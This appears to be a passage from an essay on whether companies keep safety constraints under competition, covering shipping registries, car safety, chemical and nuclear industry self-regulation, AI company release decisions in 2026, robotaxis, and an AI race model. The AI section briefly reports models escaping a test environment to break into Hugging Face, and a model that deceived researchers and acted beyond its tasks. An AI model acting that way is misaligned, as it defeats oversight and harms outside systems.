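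Governments responded to the threat of owners registering their ships abroad by offering looser rules to those who stayed. Carlisle counts eleven second registers that traditional maritime countries opened between 1984 and 1998, usually with lower taxes and more freedom to hire foreign crews.

### How ports and insurers regained some control

Several Liberian-flagged tankers caused notorious oil spills, including the *Torrey Canyon* off Britain in 1967 and the *Amoco Cadiz* off France in 1978. European governments could not make Liberia inspect its ships, but they controlled their own ports. In 1982 they signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, agreeing to inspect foreign ships that call at their ports. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and can ban repeat offenders from the whole region.

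The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections, 688 detentions and 19 bans in 2025. The Paris MoU also ranks flags on white, grey and black lists by their record over three years. The rates below are calculated from its figures for 2023–25.

| Flag | List | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | White | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| United Kingdom | White | 696 | 19 | 2.7% |
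| Marshall Islands | White | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | White | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | White | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Comoros | Black | 254 | 59 | 23% |
| Tanzania | Black | 205 | 59 | 29% |
| Cameroon | Black | 138 | 44 | 32% |

These inspections raise D, the owner's private loss in Savage's cost formula. If a detention costs $200,000 in repairs and lost earnings, an inspection costs the owner of a Cameroonian ship about $64,000 on average, and the owner of a Norwegian ship less than $3,000. Carlisle argues that publishing the records added to the pressure, because cargo owners began to avoid flags that were likely to cause delays.

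Insurers apply pressure too. An international convention requires large oil tankers to carry insurance against spills, and ports can check the certificate. Mutual insurance clubs insure most of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Their members are shipowners who cover one another's claims, so they have a financial reason to keep out badly maintained ships.

The big open registries now do well on these measures. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest each had at most one negative mark on 19 criteria, although the table comes from a shipowners' association.

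Ships have also become safer. Allianz (2022) puts total losses at more than 200 ships a year in the 1990s, and Allianz Commercial's *Safety and Shipping Review 2026* (2026) gives an average of 70 a year for 2021–25. Better ship design and navigation account for some of the improvement. Port inspections may have contributed, but the share of inspections that led to detention rose from 3 percent in 2019 to 4.18 percent in 2025.

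### Tankers outside the system

Port inspections and insurance work because most shipowners want to trade with rich countries. Since 2022, sanctions on Russian oil have created a large business for owners who do not want that trade. The G7 countries and their allies let their companies carry and insure Russian oil only if it sold below a set price. Russia turned to the "shadow fleet", mostly old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance.

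CREA's *August 2026 monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026) found that sanctioned shadow tankers carried 52 percent of Russia's seaborne oil that month. Tankers owned or insured by companies in the G7 and allied countries carried another 42 percent, so the older system still covered much of the trade. At the end of August, 45 shadow vessels were sailing under false flags, claiming registrations they did not have.

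Many of these tankers never visit a European port. The Paris MoU warns that its inspections don't cover ships that pass along the coast without stopping, though these ships can still collide or spill oil there. An Allianz executive quoted in Maritime Cyprus' *Allianz Safety and Shipping Review 2025* (2025) estimated that cleaning up a shadow tanker spill could cost $1.6 billion, which taxpayers would most likely pay. The owner would then avoid most of the private loss as well as the inspections.

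Governments have been trying to close these gaps. CREA's *June 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026) reports that Cameroon, which had become the second-largest flag for sanctioned Russian tankers, cut their number on its register from 143 to 116 in three months. The Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* describes plans to check tankers' pollution insurance certificates. *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the European Union sanctioned owners, managers and insurers that support the fleet in November 2026.

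As other flags have become harder to use, more tankers have switched to the Russian flag. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) counted 50 shadow tankers delivering oil under the Russian flag in September 2026, up from 22 a year earlier, while the number under false flags fell from 120 to 48. Russian warships have begun to escort tankers, so stopping a tanker now carries some risk of a military confrontation.

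Even an easy case can end without a penalty. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) reports that on November 13, 2026, EU forces boarded the tanker *Midag* in the Mediterranean and confirmed that it was sailing under a false flag. They then let it continue. A maritime expert cited in The Insider's *EU naval mission targeting Russia’s “shadow fleet” has no port* (2026) pointed out that the mission had nowhere to hold a detained tanker.

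The growth of the shadow fleet shows a weakness in enforcing safety rules through access to markets, although those rules did not create the fleet. Threatening to exclude owners has little effect if sanctions have already excluded them, particularly when a powerful state provides cargo, a flag and naval protection.

### Ford's 1956 campaign and Volvo's reputation

Carmakers long believed that safety did not sell, and they usually cited Ford's 1956 "Lifeguard" campaign as evidence. Ford gave its cars a steering wheel less likely to crush the driver's chest and door latches less likely to burst open, and it offered padded dashboards and seat belts as options. The executive behind the campaign was Robert McNamara, the future secretary of defense. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, repeats the story that Henry Ford II complained, "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars."

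The sales figures do not clearly support the complaint. Ford built about 1.45 million cars for the 1955 model year and 1.41 million for 1956, a fall of 3 percent. Chevrolet's production fell by 8 percent, from about 1.70 million to 1.57 million. Chevrolet remained ahead, as it had been before the campaign. By calendar year, Ford's total fell by roughly a fifth and Chevrolet's by about a tenth, but those totals mix cars from different model years.

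The options buyers chose are better evidence of what they wanted. About one in seven ordered the seat belts, which cost $9, and more than 40 percent ordered the padding. In 1957 Ford overtook Chevrolet in model-year production with longer, lower cars and little safety advertising, which suggests that styling mattered more to buyers than safety. This evidence does not show that the safety campaign drove customers away.

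Volvo is the usual counterexample. In 1959 it introduced the modern three-point seat belt, which crosses the chest and lap, and let other companies use the design. Arbel argues that the decision benefited Volvo commercially because it became one of the world's best-known car brands. But Volvo sells only about 1 percent of the world's cars, even after decades of advertising its safety. It sold its car business to Ford in 1999, and Ford sold it to the Chinese carmaker Geely in 2010 for less than a third of what it had paid.

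Volvo's history shows that safety can support a profitable niche, at least for long periods, but not that safety alone keeps a company in business. Saab, another Swedish carmaker with a strong reputation for safety, went bankrupt in 2011, and articles about how safety can be profitable rarely mention it.

Congress passed a national car safety law in 1966, and from 1968 new cars had to have seat belts. Ford no longer had to persuade buyers to choose belts over chrome, because Chevrolet had to install them too. Shipowners had been able to avoid safety rules, but foreign carmakers could not avoid this one, because it applied to every new car sold in the United States, wherever it was built.

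Cars had seat belts by the early 1980s, but only about one American in seven wore one. Use rose after states began to require it in 1984 and is now around 90 percent. Deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than three quarters since 1966, though better roads, less drunk driving and better emergency care also contributed.

The government also began publishing crash test results in 1979. Unlike airline passengers, car buyers can now compare safety ratings, which gives carmakers a reason to exceed the legal minimum. They lacked this reason when safety was hard for buyers to judge.

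### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. Public trust in the whole chemical industry fell. A few years later, the main American chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care, a program first developed in Canada. Every member had to commit to codes covering pollution, plant safety, transport and contact with neighbors.

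In the early years, companies assessed their own compliance, and the association sent no independent inspectors to check it. The association also did not expel members for failing to follow the codes. A company could therefore benefit from the program's reputation without following its codes.

The management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using government records of toxic releases from more than 3,600 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members.

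Companies with poor records were more likely to belong, and they may have had harder problems to solve, so this doesn't prove that joining made companies worse. But later work by the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, which tried to account for such differences, also found that membership raised toxic pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar plants.

The same two economists found that membership greatly reduced industrial accidents. Savage's formula may explain why. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Companies may have followed the advice that saved them money and neglected the advice that mainly helped their neighbors.

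### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear operators made a much stronger pact after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, and operators who misunderstood their instruments made the problem worse. Part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the Three Mile Island crew.

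The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO sends teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, to watch operators at work, inspect equipment and rate the plant. It shares the ratings privately with the heads of all the companies, so a chief executive with a poor score has to face peers who know about it. INPO also circulates reports of faults so that plants can learn from near misses elsewhere.

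Several pressures made companies take INPO seriously. The industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered its ratings when setting premiums. If damages from an accident exceed one plant's insurance, federal law requires all operators to contribute, up to well over $100 million per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could also shut a plant down, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the board of the company running the plant a harsh assessment of its managers, and the company's top executives soon left.

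Arbel uses INPO as an example of safety culture that came before regulation, but the NRC already licensed every reactor, and its power gave INPO's private warnings much of their force. The operators also had less to lose from cooperating than most companies do, because most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers and could pass many costs on to them. They could not move a reactor abroad to escape the rules, as shipowners could by registering a ship in Panama, and an accident at one plant might have closed all of them.

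Both safety and output improved. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. The average plant produced 56 percent of its maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, and output has since stayed around 90 percent. Going from 56 to 90 percent means about 60 percent more electricity from the same plant.

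It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined at once, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules in the same years, and crews gained experience. About a dozen reactors closed between 1989 and 1998. Several were poor performers, so closing them would have raised the average even if no other plant had improved.

Changes in ownership also helped. From 1999, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and consolidation increased reactors' output by about 10 percent, mainly through fewer and shorter shutdowns.

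Safety did not get worse at the reactors that were sold, although critics had feared that the new owners would cut corners. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at those the utilities kept. It found that safety at the sold reactors improved by some measures, even as they generated more power. A likely reason is that many faults that threaten safety also stop a reactor from producing electricity, and a company that sells at market prices loses money for every hour of shutdown.

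Hausman's study measures the effect of the sales, not of INPO, which inspected both groups. It also relies on fairly common events, such as unplanned shutdowns and fires, because meltdowns are too rare to compare. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had discovered the damage, and the NRC had agreed to let the plant run several weeks past the inspection date the agency first proposed.

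### The disputed cost of American reactors

INPO helped existing reactors run well, but American utilities had almost stopped ordering new ones. They canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 and did not order another until 2008.

Construction had become far more expensive. Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) compared reactors by overnight cost, which excludes interest, as if the plant were built overnight. In 2010 dollars, reactors begun in the late 1960s cost as little as $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity. Those still under construction at the time of Three Mile Island eventually cost between $1,800 and $11,000.

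The physicist Bernard Cohen blamed regulation for most of the increase. He estimated in 1990 that changing rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation. New requirements called for more steel, concrete, pipe and cable, and many arrived after building had begun, so workers had to tear out finished parts. Delay was expensive in itself. A utility that had borrowed $2 billion at 10 percent would owe more than $900 million in interest after four years.

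Charles Komanoff, an energy economist, compared reactors with coal plants, which faced the same rises in wages and material prices. From 1971 to 1978, the real cost per kilowatt rose by 142 percent for reactors and 68 percent for coal plants, making reactors about 44 percent more expensive relative to coal plants. The comparison may understate the effect of regulation, because coal plants also had to meet new pollution rules. Komanoff agreed with Cohen that safety rules were a major cause, but thought that many of them addressed real dangers that engineers had discovered as more reactors opened.

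Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attribute less of the rise in nuclear plant costs to regulation. They found that indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase from 1976 to 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick structure around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that. Workers also got much less done per hour than the industry had expected. These causes partly overlap, because a rule that requires more paperwork or rework can also raise supervision costs and lower productivity.

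The wide range of costs is further evidence that regulation was not the only cause of high costs. Some plants that opened in the 1980s cost several times as much per kilowatt as others, though the same federal regulator oversaw them all. The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024, cost more than twice the original estimate and were about seven years late. Their builders started with an unfinished design and had trouble with suppliers and inexperienced workers. South Korea reduced its costs over several decades by repeatedly building similar reactors, although outsiders have struggled to check its figures.

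Slower growth in demand also explains many of the lost orders. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, fast enough to double in ten years. After 1973 growth slowed to around 3 percent, a rate that would take more than 23 years to double demand. Utilities canceled dozens of reactors before Three Mile Island because they no longer needed the power and could not easily afford the interest.

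The NRC's rules applied to every reactor, so they did not put one nuclear company at a disadvantage against another. But nuclear power's main rival was coal, and the owners of coal plants paid for little of the harm their smoke caused. By European estimates, coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly from air pollution, while nuclear power causes well under one, including accidents. At that rate, a coal plant replacing one large reactor would kill nearly 200 people a year. To the extent that safety rules drove utilities from nuclear power to coal, they may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

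## How safety constraints have fared among AI companies

In the United States, a company needs a federal license to run a nuclear reactor but not to sell a new AI model. Most of the safety constraints on today's AI therefore come from AI companies themselves, and each can see whether its rivals accept the same ones.

### When customers reward safety

Customers pay for safety when a failure would hurt them and they can tell a safer product from a less safe one. A software firm that lets an AI agent edit its code will suffer if the agent deletes a database. The firm can also try two agents on the same tasks before it buys one, whereas an airline passenger cannot test airlines for crash risk.

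The same firm has little reason to pay for safeguards that keep a stranger from using the model to design a virus. Nearly all the harm from such a virus would fall on other people, and the firm may notice the safeguard only when the model refuses a legitimate request. Competition should therefore improve an AI's reliability more than its protection against misuse.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the case in which customers do bear the losses from an AI model's mistakes. One provider sells access to a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency, not the provider, loses reputation or pays the fine.

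The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each client over the fee. Each client decides how much further training to add, and finally the clients compete for customers. A client's cost per unit of sales is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the client adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's general data because it fits the client's business less well than the client's own. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the client's. The term b is the penalty for having too little safety data, β sets how quickly more data reduces that penalty, and a is the cost that would remain after perfect training.

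A client that prevents accidents lowers its own costs and takes customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the client but not for the industry, so competing clients spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits. With five clients and a product similarity (γ) of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that a client values a cost reduction 2.3 times as much as the industry does. If β is 1, the client aims for about 50 percent more safety data. But having more clients also lowers profits, and each client then spends less than it would with fewer rivals.

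The provider's return on safety spending grows with its number of clients, because it trains the model once and every client benefits. Suppose an improvement costs the provider $3 million and saves each client $500,000. Ten clients would gain $5 million, but if the provider can recover only half of that through higher fees, it gets $2.5 million and won't make the improvement. With 20 clients, it would recover $5 million and go ahead. The clients may respond by cutting their own safety work. Total protection then rises only if the provider does more than they would have done themselves.

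Closer rivalry among a fixed number of clients has a less certain effect on the provider's safety spending. If the provider charges per token (a small unit of text), a higher fee raises a client's cost on every sale. This hurts a client most when its customers can easily switch to a rival, so clients resist higher fees and the provider spends less on safety. The provider spends more under a flat subscription, and closer rivalry can raise that spending further if the clients' products are already very similar.

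Tsoy also finds that moving existing liability from clients to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. A legal minimum for safety never reduces investment in the model, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market or lead clients to do without AI.

The real market may be less favorable than these results suggest. Tsoy assumes that extra safety data never makes an AI model less useful and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. The main analysis has only one provider, so it leaves out a race between providers to release first. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that no client can use AI to drive all the others out of business. That last assumption rules out a system that could outmatch every rival, so the results cannot be used to predict whether the market would reward restraint in building one.

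### The release decisions of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because the model could break into computer systems. It gave them access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software, and offered them up to $100 million in free use. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

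Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales. The research group Epoch AI later judged that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, which suggests that Anthropic could wait without falling behind. But its lead over its nearest rival may have been shorter. The restriction also advertised the model's power, and some of the organizations with early access were large potential customers.

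OpenAI slowed its model development during the summer after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models had escaped their test environment during an internal test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it meant to release. The pause lasted two weeks. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other research jobs were waiting to move to more secure computers.

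OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. This adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored work requires. Unlike the two-week pause, it is an ongoing expense. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a total figure.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for hacking. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month with stronger safeguards.

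On September 28, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to work much better without human help. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

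OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold back an agent that ignores instructions, because such an agent is dangerous and its faults would have directly hurt customers. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview is better evidence of a willingness to lose sales, because it mainly protected people who were not customers.

Nobody outside the companies can measure what these decisions cost, because neither company publishes sales figures that would show what customers would have bought without the delay. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and Gangwar notes that it had launched two more models, Sol and Luna, only a week before the cancellation. A company short of computing power can also use the capacity it saves by withholding a model to serve other customers.

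Total revenue is also little help in judging how the restriction on Mythos Preview affected Anthropic. The company announced in early April that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but that growth came before the restriction could have had much effect. Market share is hard to interpret too, because the leading companies release new models so often that a change in share rarely has one clear cause.

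### What companies promise if a rival goes ahead

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its models need. OpenAI wrote that if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival.

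Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The change came shortly after reports, summarized by The Decoder, that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's head of preparedness replied that automated testing had helped the company strike a good balance. Google DeepMind included a similar reservation in its February 2025 framework, writing that its use of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

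Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. It included a commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one security standard so that it no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question did not depend much on such theft.

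Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its safety policy on February 24. The new policy drops the pledge to pause and separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

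The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described in 2019. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors do and apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

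| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from what the policy omits, and its case matters most for a controlled superintelligence with a less constrained rival. Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and in the July version it says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but neither statement commits it to pausing.

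*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many close observers consider the change a broken commitment, and that some now regard all such promises from AI companies as worthless. Anthropic gave up the constraint because it expected competition to make it harmful, but conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused alone and careless rivals took over, had "not yet arisen." Less than two months after dropping the pledge, the company restricted Mythos Preview, so it was still willing to hold a model back.

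OpenAI's policy is still stricter on paper. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level. If the company relaxed these requirements, it would have to announce the exception. But OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject the advice of the internal safety group that reviews these decisions. Anthropic's policy also leaves decisions to the company, although outside experts must review some of its risk reports.

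Both companies now argue that the remedy has to cover everyone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for leading developers to act together and for governments to intervene so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. Some shared duties already exist. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework showing how it meets a California law on AI transparency and the European Union's code of practice, which both also apply to its main competitors.

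The California law mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue. Each company writes its own framework, so the law doesn't hold all of them to the same level of safety.

Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals works only if Anthropic can tell which rivals are careful. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If competitors admitted similar assessors, each company could have better evidence of how careful the others are without seeing their trade secrets.

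### The dispute over military use

Anthropic lost business over another constraint in the same week it dropped its pledge to pause. In July 2025 it had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The department wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose.

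Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on February 26, 2026. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could combine scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. According to the statement, the department had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use emergency powers to force it to remove the limits. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

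The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Hours later OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. OpenAI also described limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted the department's language about all lawful purposes. The public has not seen both contracts in full, so it is hard to say how much less restrictive OpenAI's terms are.

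Anthropic sued in March. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered that case.

The direct loss was small, since $200 million is less than 1 percent of the $30 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by April. The larger danger was that defense contractors and other companies would stop using Claude. Anthropic executives told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The company also gained some public support, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store that weekend. Revenue kept growing, but nobody can say how fast it would have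 grown without the dispute.

In Tsoy's model, clients want a safer product because its failures hurt them. A weapon that attacks the wrong target also hurts the Defense Department, yet the department treated the limits as a defect, and a competitor was ready to take the business. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, had warned that talk of an AI arms race with China was lowering safety standards for military AI. They argue that adversaries could exploit the weaknesses of unreliable systems, putting American forces at a disadvantage.

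That supports Amodei's point about reliability. But Khlaaf and Myers West also object to technologists deciding how much risk society should accept, and the department could raise the same objection against Anthropic. They point out that the United States set its safety limits for nuclear systems through public institutions, even during the arms race with the Soviet Union. A law on surveillance and autonomous weapons would also bind every American supplier, so the department could not escape the limits by changing companies.

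### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are an AI product whose failures people can see. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber stopped its road tests for months and sold its self-driving business in December 2020, after the pandemic had also hurt the company's finances.

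Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, failed more abruptly. Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* describes a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over, did not detect her underneath, and dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise then submitted a crash report that left out the dragging. Cruise lost its operating permit, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company, eventually shut it down. Cruise might have survived if it had reported the crash honestly.

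Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, now provides more than 95 percent of US robotaxi rides. By February 2026 its cars had driven 200 million miles with two fatalities, a record Bauranov calls somewhat better than that of human drivers. American roads had 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, so average driving over the same distance would result in 2.2 deaths. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 60 percent chance of two or fewer deaths over that distance, so the record on deaths does not yet show that Waymo is safer.

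Injuries are more common, so they allow a clearer comparison. Waymo's own researchers found that its cars, over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. Waymo has a financial interest in that result, but the comparison relies partly on crash reports that companies must file with the government.

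Waymo has repeated some of its competitors' mistakes. Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, kept moving and scraped five parked vehicles with the barrier. Waymo's cars also illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year. Bauranov, a consultant who used to research aviation safety, argues that the industry keeps repeating such failures because nobody requires one company to fix a fault that another has discovered. States attract companies by loosening their rules, and the federal car safety agency lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

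Waymo's success fits the view that caution helps companies compete, but three companies are a small sample. Waymo also started earlier and had a parent company that could fund it through years of losses. Uber and Cruise each had a crash that the public could understand and trace to one company, and Cruise faced a regulator that could take its cars off the road within weeks.

Waymo also had time to develop its service. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a fully driverless service to the general public only in 2020. Cruise expanded quickly in San Francisco, but that could not stop Waymo from operating there later. The AI companies competed under similar conditions in 2026. OpenAI could shelve a model in September and sell its successor in November because no rival had a system capable of permanently shutting it out of the market in those weeks.

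## How a lasting safety cost adds up in races and growth

A company that withholds a model for two months loses about two months of that model's sales. A constraint that slows all the company's later work can cost it more each year if its growth depends on what it has already built.

### A single delay and a slower rate of growth

An airline that spends twenty cents more per passenger on safety this year will spend twenty cents more next year too. The cost recurs but does not compound, because those twenty cents have little effect on how many people want to fly next year. A safety cost may compound for an AI developer that puts its income into computers and uses its AI systems to design better ones, because whatever it gives up this year also reduces what it can invest next year.

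In a made-up example, two rivals start with equal resources. The constrained one doubles its resources every 12 months and the other every 10. After five years the constrained rival has grown 32-fold and the other 64-fold, so the constrained rival's share of their combined resources has fallen from a half to a third. It falls to a fifth after ten years and a seventeenth after twenty.

A modest safety overhead could produce this gap. If a developer with a fixed amount of computing power took on OpenAI's 20 percent monitoring overhead for all its work, it could do only five sixths as much. If its growth rate fell in proportion, its doubling time would rise from 10 months to 12.

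A one-time cost lowers a rival's share only once. Suppose both rivals double every 10 months, but one first stops for 10 months to fix a safety problem. It falls one doubling behind, so its share drops to a third. Twenty years later its share is still a third, because both have grown at the same rate since the pause.

A head start gives the constrained side time. If it starts ten times larger than its rival and doubles every 12 months while the rival doubles every 10, its lead halves every five years, and the two are equal after about 16.6 years. Few advantages in technology last that long, so a slightly lower growth rate may never decide the contest.

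A company can prosper with a third of a market, but if the first rival to reach some level of capability can stop everyone else, all that matters is who gets there first. If that level requires 64 times the starting resources, the less constrained rival might arrive after 60 months and the more constrained one after 72. If it requires only four times the starting resources, they would arrive after 20 and 24 months, so the more constrained rival could win with a head start of just over four months. A lasting slowdown therefore does more damage in a long race than in a short one, while a one-time delay adds the same number of months to both.

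These calculations assume that growth rates stay constant and that neither side copies the other. They also leave out accidents. The less constrained rival's resources double relative to the other side's every five years, so an accident that halved them once every five years would cancel its advantage.

### A race in which teams choose their own safety

The size of the safety tax may itself depend on the competition. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five variables:

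- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or hostility between teams. At 0, a team does not mind if another succeeds. At 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

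The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so everyone's risk depends only on the winner's safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e.

Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point. If µ, the range of capability, is 10, that point is only a tenth of the range, so the most skilled team usually wins and teams have little reason to take risks. If µ is close to 0, teams are almost equally skilled and abandon precautions altogether.

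The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful team, is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

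s = µ / (en)

or complete safety if µ is at least en. More teams and more hostility both lower s. With many teams, each expects to lose anyway, so it has less to fear from making its own rare win more dangerous.

The table gives the chance of disaster in five cases, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Teams (n) | Hostility (e) | µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
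|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
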